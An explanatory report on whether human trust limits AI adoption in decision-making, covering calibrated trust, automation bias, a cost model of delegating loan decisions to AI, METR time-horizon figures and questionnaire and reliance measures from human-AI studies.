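# Does human trust limit how fast AI is adopted for decisions? Trust, calibration and automation bias

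## Trust, reliance and adoption: the terms of the question

Artificial intelligence (AI) can advise on many decisions that people still make themselves, and in some cases it could decide alone. A common explanation for its slow adoption is that people distrust machines. Researchers studied trust in automation long before modern AI, mostly among pilots and plant operators, and found that people both ignored good advice from machines and followed bad advice. Whether distrust limits adoption therefore depends a good deal on whose trust we mean and what counts as adoption.

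### One loan, four levels of adoption

Adoption means the use of AI in decisions, and it can stop at any of four levels. For example, a bank might have software that estimates, from the record of past loans, how likely an applicant is to repay. At the first level, the bank merely has the software. At the second, its loan officers consult it, and at the third, they follow its advice. At the fourth, which this report calls "delegation", the software decides without anyone reviewing the individual case.

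The loan officer's trust hardly matters when a lender buys the software, because managers make that decision. They have to expect that it will be worth the money and that the regulator will accept it. Consulting the tool also takes little trust, since looking at a score doesn't commit the officer to following it. Trust matters most when the officer decides whether to act on the score. An officer who thinks an applicant is creditworthy and then sees a high-risk label has to decide which judgement deserves more weight.

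Even there, the bank can take the choice away. Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomised field experiment with 428 lenders who used a machine-generated credit score. Some could adjust the model at their own discretion, while the rest could not and relied mainly on the score, so their opinion of it could have little effect on their decisions. Following the AI more often is also not always better. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers decided more accurately and more fairly when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. A bank that judged its rollout by how often officers agreed with the score could end up with worse loans.

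Under full delegation the officer drops out. The trust that counts is then management's, and it concerns average performance over thousands of loans.

One lender has moved through these levels in an unexpected order. According to the slides of a field study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people made all of its small-business loan decisions from 2016 to 2020, AI alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then loan officers have decided with the AI's recommendation in front of them. The lender brought people back because it wanted to reach clients for whom "soft" information, the kind rarely found in accounts, matters more, and because it had to respond to a government cap on interest rates. Neither reason is distrust in the ordinary sense, though the first implies that the software lacked something.

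The accompanying paper, *The Value of Man in AI Man*, explains that the officer now holds a short online interview with the borrower and the colleague handling the application, and may approve a loan that the AI would refuse. The interview is part of the verification cost, the time and money spent checking an AI's output. To find out what the officers add, the researchers compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with the profit that the AI's own terms would have brought. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy is harder to achieve because the pair has to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

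### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard definition of trust in this field. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's recommendations. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs the task at hand.

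Other scholars define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is already an intention to act. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. In their account, beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action only if circumstances allow. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, so anyone who treats trust as behaviour will mistake the effects of these factors for effects of trust.

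People sometimes rely on systems they distrust. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools such as COMPAS, software that estimates the risk that a defendant will offend again. Many thought the tools were not particularly reliable predictors but preferred to use them anyway, because following them carried less personal and professional risk. Some physicians face similar pressure from NarxCare, a system that guides drug prescribing. Doctors who depart from its recommendations may be flagged as overprescribers and could eventually lose their licences.

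People may also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A loan officer may believe every score and still work through each file by hand because the bank's rules require it. So heavy use is weak evidence of trust, and a survey that finds distrust does not show that people will refuse the tool.

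### Calibrated trust and calibrated confidence

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See add that trust should also have resolution and specificity. Trust has resolution when it rises and falls with differences in capability, and specificity when it attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the machine as a whole.

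An officer can accept software's advice as often as it is right and still rely on it poorly. Suppose the software gives the right yes-or-no answer on 80% of applicants, and an officer who knows this accepts its advice 80% of the time but has no idea which answers are wrong. The officer then accepts wrong advice in 16% of all cases (0.8 × 0.2), which is over-reliance, and rejects right advice in another 16%, which is under-reliance. The officer is correct 68% of the time, compared with 80% for always following the software. Appropriate reliance requires telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference, which this officer cannot do.

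Calibrated confidence, unlike calibrated trust, is a property of the AI. If the software gives each applicant in a group an 80% chance of repaying, and 80% of them do repay, its confidence is calibrated at that level. Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other, because an officer can ignore calibrated probabilities or learn from experience to discount inflated ones. Calibrated confidence can also be uninformative. If 90% of all applicants repay, software that prints "90%" on every file is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the officer choose between them.

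Both ideas require someone who can eventually tell what the right answer was. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many real decisions don't meet this condition. In their example, a storm is coming and a hiker asks an AI tool which path to take. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is hurt. The hiker's trust was warranted, but the decision still went badly because distance was only part of what mattered. Benk and Sokol accept calibrated trust as a goal for well-defined problems. Lending is an intermediate case, because a bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repay but never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

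### Errors in both directions

Much of this vocabulary comes from aviation research. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

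Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (1998), gave the classic definition of automation bias as errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The errors come in two types. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when an officer refuses a sound applicant because of a mistaken high-risk label, even though the file contains healthy accounts. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an officer fails to examine forged accounts because the fraud check raised no alarm. Either error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available, so someone who follows a wrong score with nothing else to go on has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

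Automation complacency is the failure to monitor a system that usually works. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground without the crew stepping in. In a review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) note that researchers disagree over whether complacency and automation bias are separate. Complacency concerns how people monitor a system and automation bias how they make decisions, but omission errors could plausibly count as either.

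Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish between use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance. Disuse is neglect of automation that would help. A common cause of disuse is false alarms, which become more likely when designers overlook how rare the event is. If one loan application in a thousand is fraudulent and a detector wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, officers will investigate about fifty false alarms for each real fraud. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who must supervise it, which can lead those people to misuse or disuse the automation. Lee and See (2004) later linked misuse and disuse to trust, with overtrust leading to misuse and distrust to disuse.

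Algorithm aversion is narrower than disuse. It means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when that advice is known to be better than one's own judgement or another person's. Experimenters have often seen it in people who have watched the algorithm make a mistake. The officer who switches off a detector with fifty false alarms for each fraud may be using their time sensibly rather than showing algorithm aversion.

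### What kind of error is automation bias?

Researchers explain automation bias in three ways. Some attribute it to excess trust, in which people believe the machine is better than it is. Mosier and Skitka described a mental shortcut, in which people save effort by relying on the automated cue instead of searching the evidence. Others point to limited attention, which busy operators shift to tasks the machine is not handling.

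The best early test is in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, from the late 1990s. Eighty students worked on a simplified flight task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. On six events the aid stayed silent. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students obeyed 3.92 times. Yet they had not overrated it. They put its reliability at about 81%, when the true figure was 94%. (Over all 100 events the aid still helped, with about 89 correct responses against 84.)

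That weakens the excess-trust account but does not refute it. Students who made more errors also believed more strongly that the aid improved their accuracy and that it had taken over responsibility for the task.

Skitka then asked whether people who obey a wrong instruction have seen the contrary evidence and discounted it, or have never looked. Seventy other students read about an aircraft whose computer and gauges pointed to different failing engines, with the reliability of each source stated. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), they averaged 0.01. Two further scenarios, with a car and a nuclear plant, also gave averages close to zero. The bias disappeared when both sources were in plain view, which suggests that the students in the flight task had mostly not looked at the contrary evidence. But these were choices on paper, and real systems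 seldom show how reliable each reading is.

Without such figures, the label "AI" alone may affect whether people follow advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which players first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group chose to cooperate despite their own reading of the record. The share was 44% among those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI, while the same advice from an "expert" had no significant effect.

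Jovchevski and colleagues conclude that automation bias is two phenomena. In the weak form, the person never checks the available evidence. In the strong form, the person looks at the evidence but defers to the machine anyway. Their other main example of the strong form is a study in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance. The experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's in 67 cases, which helped in 29 and did harm in 38.

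A sceptic can answer that an unsure expert who has had good experience with the system defers rationally and is sometimes unlucky. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that calibration depends on how the system performs, not on the user's self-confidence. Their reply does not fully answer the objection, since deferring to a system that is usually right will produce some bad outcomes even when the trust is exactly warranted. Their loan example is more convincing because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the score. The officer leans towards approving an applicant with irregular but legitimate income, but the AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer defers, citing good past experience, despite knowing that the training data contained too few gig workers.

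The attention account fits the finding that overload keeps people from checking. But it cannot fully explain automation bias, because the bias also occurs in people who have only one task.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If officers trust the score too much, a bank should show them where and how often it fails. If they do not look for contrary evidence, the bank should put it beside the score and make checking easy. If they are overloaded, it should give them fewer files. Telling people to be careful does little. In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, errors did not fall when students were told they must verify the aid's directives, when the word "Verify" appeared on the screen, or when they had a second crew member. Training that explained omission and commission errors cut commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but did not change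 omission errors. Romeo and Conti find that explanations of an AI's output often fail to improve decisions, and they prefer getting people to do some verification themselves.

### Four candidate answers

Something can slow adoption without being the binding constraint. The binding constraint is the limit whose removal, with all else unchanged, would raise adoption, and there are four main candidates. People may trust AI too little and reject systems that would serve them better than their own judgement. The systems may be too unreliable on the tasks that matter, in which case the caution is justified. Institutions may be slow because liability, regulation and working routines take years to change, whatever people think of the software. Or people may already trust AI too much and hand over decisions faster than the systems' performance warrants.

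## When distrust is the limit: a model of delegation

A simple comparison of costs can distinguish the four candidates, at least in theory. The comparison is easiest for full delegation, where the firm saves the wages of the person who used to decide and accepts the software's mistakes in place of that person's.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose that a person costs c_h per case and decides wrongly in a share e_h of cases. The AI costs c_a per case and errs at the rate e_a. Each error costs the firm L. If an AI made the error, the firm may have to pay k on top, for example because a court treats a mistake more severely when no person took the decision. The average case then costs c_h + e_h L with a person and c_a + e_a (L + k) with the AI. Delegation pays if the AI's error rate is below the rate at which the two are equal:

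`e* = (c_h − c_a + e_h L) / (L + k)`

Suppose a loan officer costs $20 per application and the AI costs $1. The officer is wrong in 5% of cases, a wrong decision costs the bank $1,000, and there is no extra liability. The officer then costs $70 per application, mistakes included, and the AI breaks even at an error rate of 6.9%. The AI can make more mistakes than the officer because the $19 it saves on each application covers another 1.9 percentage points of error. That allowance shrinks as errors become more expensive. If a mistake cost $100,000, the AI would have to be practically as accurate as the officer.

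The bank's managers decide whether to delegate based on the error rate they expect, but the bank's profit depends on the true rate. Distrust is the binding constraint only if the true rate is below break-even and the managers believe it is above.

| What limits adoption | True error | Believed error | Extra liability | Break-even | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | 3% | 10% | none | 6.9% | Bank keeps its officers and forgoes $39 per case |
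| Reliability | 9% | 9% | none | 6.9% | Bank keeps its officers and avoids losing $21 per case |
| Liability | 3% | 3% | $2,000 | 2.3% | Bank keeps its officers, since delegating would cost $21 more per case |
| Nothing (over-trust) | 9% | 3% | none | 6.9% | Bank delegates and loses $21 per case |

In each of the first three situations, an outsider would see a bank that does not let software decide, so low adoption is poor evidence of distrust.

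Two limits can also apply at once, each enough to prevent delegation. If the true error rate is 3%, managers believe it is 10%, and the extra liability is $2,000, the bank would delegate only if both the belief were corrected and the liability were removed. An experiment that changed one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

The decision to delegate also depends on who bears the loss. If a wrong refusal costs $1,000, but the bank bears only $200 and the applicant bears the rest, the bank breaks even at an error rate of 14.5%. It may then delegate sooner than applicants would like, even if it estimates the AI's error rate accurately.

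### Adding a human reviewer

The bank can also have an officer check the AI's decisions. If checking costs v per case and catches a share s of the AI's errors, the average case costs c_a + v + (1 − s) e_a (L + k). The software with a 9% error rate is too unreliable to decide alone, but with a reviewer who costs $10 per case and catches 60% of its errors, the total is $47, well below the officer's $70. An AI that is too unreliable for delegation can therefore still be worth using as an adviser.

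The result depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches. In Skitka's flight experiment, students followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions. A reviewer who let through the same share of errors would bring the cost to almost $70, eliminating the gain. Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If the more careful reviewer overturned only 2% of them, that would add about $18 per case and eliminate most of the saving.

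The same $10 check, with its 60% catch rate, costs more than it saves once the AI's error rate drops below about 1.7%. The bank may still keep the reviewer because of liability. Suppose the error rate is 3%, the extra liability is $2,000, and a person's signature is enough to remove that liability. A reviewer who catches no errors then brings the cost to $41, compared with $91 for delegation and $70 for the officer. Whether a signature is enough is a question of law, but where it is, the bank has a reason to pay for a review that catches no errors.

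### Why justified trust lags behind capability

Managers have to estimate the software's true error rate from cases, and a short record without errors proves little. If the error rate is p, the chance that the software gets all of n independent cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So n cases without an error rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate above about 3/n.

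Thirty cases without an error are still consistent with an error rate of up to 10%, which is what the distrustful managers in the table believed. Their distrust may come from having seen too few cases rather than from a bias against machines. Their attitude to risk matters too. Someone who started out thinking all error rates equally likely would expect a rate of about 3% after thirty clean cases, and might well delegate. If the managers have seen too few cases, the remedy is a longer trial rather than reassurance.

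Getting the bound below 6.9% takes 44 cases without an error. Software with a true error rate of 3% would do this only about one time in four, so the bank should plan for a longer trial with some errors in it. Six errors in 200 cases, for instance, would put the bound just under 6%.

Where people already do very well, it takes many cases to show that an AI is good enough. Showing that it errs less than once in 1,000 cases takes some 3,000 cases without an error. An office that handles 20 cases a day needs about seven months to collect them, and a lender needs longer because it has to wait to see who repays. If the supplier replaces the model after five months, the record describes software that the office no longer uses. The old evidence keeps some value because successive versions tend to be similar, but a version that is better on average can be worse on a particular kind of case, and nobody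 knows in advance which kind. Frequent new versions can therefore keep justified trust well below what the AI can actually do, even if every version is good.

A bank can test a new version on thousands of past applications in an afternoon. This helps a great deal, but the archive has no outcomes for applicants whom the bank refused. A language model may also have seen the answers during training. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this from a popular set of programming problems. Models located the faulty file from the problem description much more often in projects that the test covers than in other projects. The 3/n rule also assumes that cases are independent, but software that misreads one pay slip of a particular kind will probably misread all the others of that kind.

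### Why half of long tasks is not enough

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined it as how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on mostly software tasks and compared those times with the models' success on the same tasks. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months.

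At a 50% error rate, delegation in the loan example would cost $501 per case, which is far too much. Estimating how long a task can be before the AI becomes too unreliable requires an assumption about how success declines with length. Suppose a model is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of work. If it succeeds on 50% of 27-hour tasks, it would succeed on 80% of tasks just under 9 hours long, 99% of tasks about 23 minutes long, and 99.9% of tasks little more than 2 minutes long.

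Even these figures may be optimistic. Margondai and colleagues, drawing on an analysis by Toby Ord, put the 80% horizon at roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon, whereas my assumption of constant risk would give a third.

The drop was even steeper for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, from 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success to 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

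The trend in horizons is also more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn a 27-hour horizon into one of 12 or 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the scale is also uneven, since going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A firm deciding whether to delegate needs to know the level, although a forecaster can tolerate uncertainty about it.

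Real work is messier than test tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on agents that work for the company's own researchers. In October the agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. An agent with a 27-hour horizon and constant risk would be expected to complete about 93% of three-hour tasks. The rate also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. A task may still succeed after a researcher steps in, so Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) goes too far in treating the other 75% as failures. But a firm cannot fully delegate a task that needs a person to step in.

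Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples are doubtful because Naam had to convert a general capability score into task lengths, but the direction of the difference is consistent with OpenAI's own numbers.

Still, a 50% success rate can be enough when failures are cheap and easy to spot. Suppose a 27-hour programming task costs $1,620 in wages, an AI attempt costs $50, and tests that reliably reveal a failure cost $100. Trying the AI first and giving its failures to a programmer costs $960 on average. If nobody notices the failures and each does $10,000 of damage, the average cost is over $5,000. These two situations differ in the cost of verification, which the time horizon does not measure.

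### Trust gap or missing abilities?

Writing for the consultancy PwC, Bates and Henderson (2026) argue in *The AI trust dividend* that AI is advancing faster than organisations can confidently deploy it. They think building AI is now seldom the hard part. A project needs approval, then employees have to adopt it and customers have to accept it, and a lack of trust can stop it at each point. They report that public companies with the fewest trust concerns returned nine percentage points more to shareholders over a year than those with the most.

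PwC sells services for building trust in AI, and both authors hold senior posts in that business. Their figure is also only a correlation, and companies whose AI works well would have fewer concerns about it. One of their cases fits the reliability explanation better. A British bank and PwC tested over 1,400 outputs of an AI assistant, and its accuracy on complex tasks rose from 40% to 85% after they improved it, so distrust of the first version would have been justified. What PwC calls building trust is largely testing and controls, which can make a system more trustworthy as well as more trusted.

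The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science, argues in *AI & Human Behaviour* that adoption is driven by motivation and capability as well as trust, by which it means the belief that an AI fits one's values. It cites a pilot in hospital emergency departments where nudges, including comparisons with colleagues, raised the use of an AI decision tool from 21% to 39%. In the team's own experiment, 53% of people used a chatbot that filled the page, compared with 31% and 26% in two groups given one in a small box. Inconvenience seems to explain this difference better than distrust does.

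The team also cites studies in which 11–39% of participants opposed AI, mostly on moral grounds, and said that proof of its benefits would not change their minds. In the model, such an objection works more like an added penalty for delegating than like part of the believed error rate, so no trial, however long, would remove it.

If distrust binds, then showing people good evidence about an unchanged system should increase its use, and decisions should get better as a result.

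The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has long argued that the models lack the necessary abilities. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that it was hard to get ordinary humanlike work out of them, mainly because they could not keep learning on the job, and denied that large companies were holding back because their managers were "too stodgy". An employee who makes a mistake in the first week can learn from the correction and make fewer errors with experience. In *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish*, Patel dismissed the slow-diffusion explanation as "cope" for models' lack of the capabilities needed for broad economic value.

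Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. The main reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where answers can be checked. Patel thought AI research seemed to reward the same skill at well-scoped problems. This changed Patel's estimate of how soon the missing abilities will arrive, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still held that weak learning makes current models less productive and rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

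On this view, adoption should follow ability closely. Reassuring people should do little to spread a system that cannot do the job, and firms should quickly adopt one that can, whatever their staff think of AI. METR's results on judgement give the view some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Like those tasks, many decisions in firms and public offices have no known right answer to check against.

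### Slow organisations and excess trust

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI does much better on checkable tasks than on open-ended ones, and they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Yet they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They see such delays as changeable and ask how drug testing could become faster.

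Narayanan and Kapoor laid the groundwork in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. These happen at different speeds, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected the large economic effects to take decades. Slides by Narayanan illustrate the gap between having a tool and depending on it. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Slow organisations or gaps in AI's abilities could explain those figures equally well.

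The cost comparison can accommodate this position if it includes a fixed cost of reorganising. Suppose the bank must spend $390,000 on new procedures, retraining and connecting the software to its records. If the software saves $39 per application, the bank needs 10,000 applications to recover the money. A small lender may never process that many, even if its managers know the true error rate and face no extra liability. If the cost of reorganising is the main limit, new firms that build their routines around AI should adopt it before old ones do, and better models alone should make less difference than Patel expects.

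The two sides disagree most about whether a better model also makes reorganising cheaper. Firms already know how to take on a new employee, so an AI that could learn a job the way an employee does would need few new procedures, and much of the $390,000 would disappear. But such an AI would not shorten a clinical trial or change who is liable for a mistake.

Researchers on automation bias worry that people adopt AI too easily. Margondai and colleagues call automatic endorsement, accepting the output without checking it, the main way teams of people and AI fail. The systems are part of the cause. They cite a 2024 study in which language models, now old, put their confidence at 80–100% whether or not they were right, so users had little warning of errors. They also cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers who described 936 uses of generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported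 less critical thinking, although the survey cannot show whether one caused the other.

This evidence mostly concerns people who already work with an AI. It is more relevant to whether they follow its advice and how many errors a reviewer catches than to whether managers will let software decide alone. If excess trust is the main problem, we would expect adoption to rise ahead of performance, and firms to pull back once the losses become visible. A campaign that convinces managers that the error rate is 3% gains the bank $39 per case if the figure is correct, but costs it $21 per case if the true rate is 9%.

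## How trust and reliance are measured

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching what people do with advice. The two kinds of measure often give conflicting results, and some measures of reliance do not distinguish good use of AI from bad.

### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force that became a journal article in 2000. It has 12 statements about a system, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Researchers commonly reverse the ratings of the unfavourable statements and average all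 12.

Jian and colleagues started from words rather than a theory of trust. Seven graduate students in English or linguistics helped them settle on 96 words connected with trust, and another 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust. Then 30 people compared 30 of the words in pairs and judged how similar they were. Ten of them did this with automated systems in mind, and the 12 statements came from the groups of similar words in those ten people's answers. For example, "deception", "lie" and "phony" fell into one group, which became "The system is deceptive".

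Some of the resulting statements are awkward. A credit score has no intentions, so a loan officer may not know how to answer "The system behaves in an underhanded manner". Another statement is about familiarity, but an officer can distrust a system precisely because they know it well. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's scale database gave the scale 6 out of 13 points on a checklist of good practice. They found no definition of trust in the original article and no test of the scale's reliability or validity. They also could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements or only the words.

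A more basic dispute is whether distrust is simply low trust. Jian and colleagues thought so, because the more strongly people linked a word to trust, the less they linked it to distrust (the correlation was about −0.95). But this finding about how people understand words doesn't show that a person who has little trust in a particular system must also distrust it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024) tested the scale on 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. Their answers did not fit a single dimension and suggested separate ones for trust and distrust.

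If so, averaging all 12 ratings loses information. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) raises the same objection. An officer who rates every statement 4 gets an average of 4. One who rates every statement 6, agreeing with both the praise and the warnings, gets 4.3. Their scores are almost the same, although the first officer has no strong views and the second may have good reasons to agree with both.

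McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two dimensions but judged the scale more favourably. In one of their studies, 270 people read short stories about an AI, such as an assistant that recommends phone plans. Average trust in the assistant was 5.0 if its previous recommendation had worked out well and 3.4 if it had not, so the scale responds to performance. Trust scores, together with a few other characteristics, explained over 70% of the variation in whether people intended to follow the system. McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-statement version, short enough to use repeatedly during a task.

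However, people were stating their intentions about an imaginary system just after rating their trust in it, which probably made the two sets of answers more consistent. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues observe in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that designers routinely aim for high trust scores even though trust may not predict reliance perfectly. Researchers have to watch people use a system to find out how they rely on it.

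### Deciding before and after advice

Most experiments on reliance now use the judge-advisor design, in which a person makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. Researchers compare the two decisions to see what the advice changed. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 used some form of this design.

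The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the advice. The switch fraction covers only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, and gives the share in which the person went over to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

`weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)`

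Suppose an officer puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 60%, the software puts it at 80%, and the officer settles on 65%. The weight of advice is 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means that the officer adopted it fully. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would give this officer a weight of 4.)

All three measures have the same weakness, which is that they take no account of whether the advice was right. Two newer measures do:

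`relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched to the right answer / cases where only the AI was right at first`

`relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept the right answer / cases where only the person was right at first`

RAIR falls when people reject good advice, and RSR falls when they accept bad advice.

### One hundred loan applications

In a hypothetical example, two loan officers, Ana and Ben, decide on the same 100 applications, and the right answer to each is known. Before seeing any advice, each officer is right on 70% of the applications, while the AI is right on 80%. Each officer and the AI are both right on 58 applications, only the officer is right on 12, and only the AI is right on 22. Both are wrong on the remaining 8, where they give the same wrong answer because the only options are yes and no.

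Ana switches to the AI's answer on 11 of the 22 applications where only the AI is right, and on 3 of the 12 where only she is. Her RAIR is 50% and her RSR is 75%. She gets 58 + 11 + 9 = 78 answers right, more than she would alone but fewer than the AI. Ben switches on 2 of the 22 applications where only the AI is right, and on all 12 where only he is. He gets 60 right, ten fewer than he would have without the advice.

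| Officer | Agreement | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 41% | 50% | 75% | 78% |
| Ben | 80% | 41% | 9% | 0% | 60% |
| Someone who always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Someone who never looks at the advice | 66% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Someone who always picks the right answer of the two | 88% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

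Measures of agreement and switching do not distinguish Ana from Ben. Agreement is also high even without reliance on the AI, since an officer who never looks at its advice still agrees with it on 66 applications.

RAIR and RSR distinguish the two officers, but neither is much use unless we know how often each kind of disagreement occurs. Final accuracy here is 58 + (22 × RAIR) + (12 × RSR). Ana is more discerning than someone who follows the AI blindly, but she gets two fewer applications right because the AI is right in most of the disagreements. With her present RSR, she would have to accept good advice on at least 14 of the 22 applications to beat the AI.

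Both rates are also based on few cases. In an experiment with 20 tasks and the same proportions, each participant would see only two or three cases where only the AI was wrong, so luck would largely determine any one person's RSR.

### Three definitions of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis group the field's definitions of appropriate reliance into three views. All three are based on the same eight combinations, in which the initial decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong.

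Ten of the 22 studies take the traditional view, in which only the advice and the final decision matter. Every wrong decision counts as over-reliance or under-reliance and every right one as appropriate reliance, so the share of appropriate reliance equals final accuracy. This method also attributes to the advice mistakes that people had already made before seeing it. Ana over-relies in 11 cases on this view, but 8 of them would count as over-reliance even if she had ignored the advice, because her initial decisions were already wrong.

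Another ten studies take the appropriateness view, which covers only the cases where either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both. RAIR and RSR come from this view. This approach removes the false blame, but it also leaves out every case where both were wrong. Those cases can matter, for example when an officer who is unsure about an application might have looked at it again, but stops when the AI gives the same wrong answer.

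Two studies take the dominance view, which keeps all eight combinations and sorts them by whether the outcome was beneficial or detrimental. It includes cases where a person abandons a right answer that the AI also gave. Its terms are confusing because correcting a mistake by following right advice counts as "beneficial over-reliance", while most researchers use "over-reliance" only for accepting wrong advice. On this view, Ana over-relies in 14 cases, 11 of them beneficial, so comparing over-reliance figures from different studies is risky without checking the definition used in each.

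### What the studies can tell us

Of the 22 studies, 20 used lay participants, mostly crowd workers recruited online. Seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Nearly half set tasks that had little to do with the participants' expertise. Tasks across the 22 studies included identifying birds and finding a way through a maze. An experienced loan officer who has to answer for bad loans may well behave differently from these participants.

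Raees and Papangelis also think that the field somewhat neglects under-reliance, which is the error that matters most if distrust limits adoption. Thirteen studies report a measure of over-reliance, and only eight report one of under-reliance. But ten studies report RAIR, which also reflects how often people reject good advice, so the imbalance is smaller than those two counts imply.

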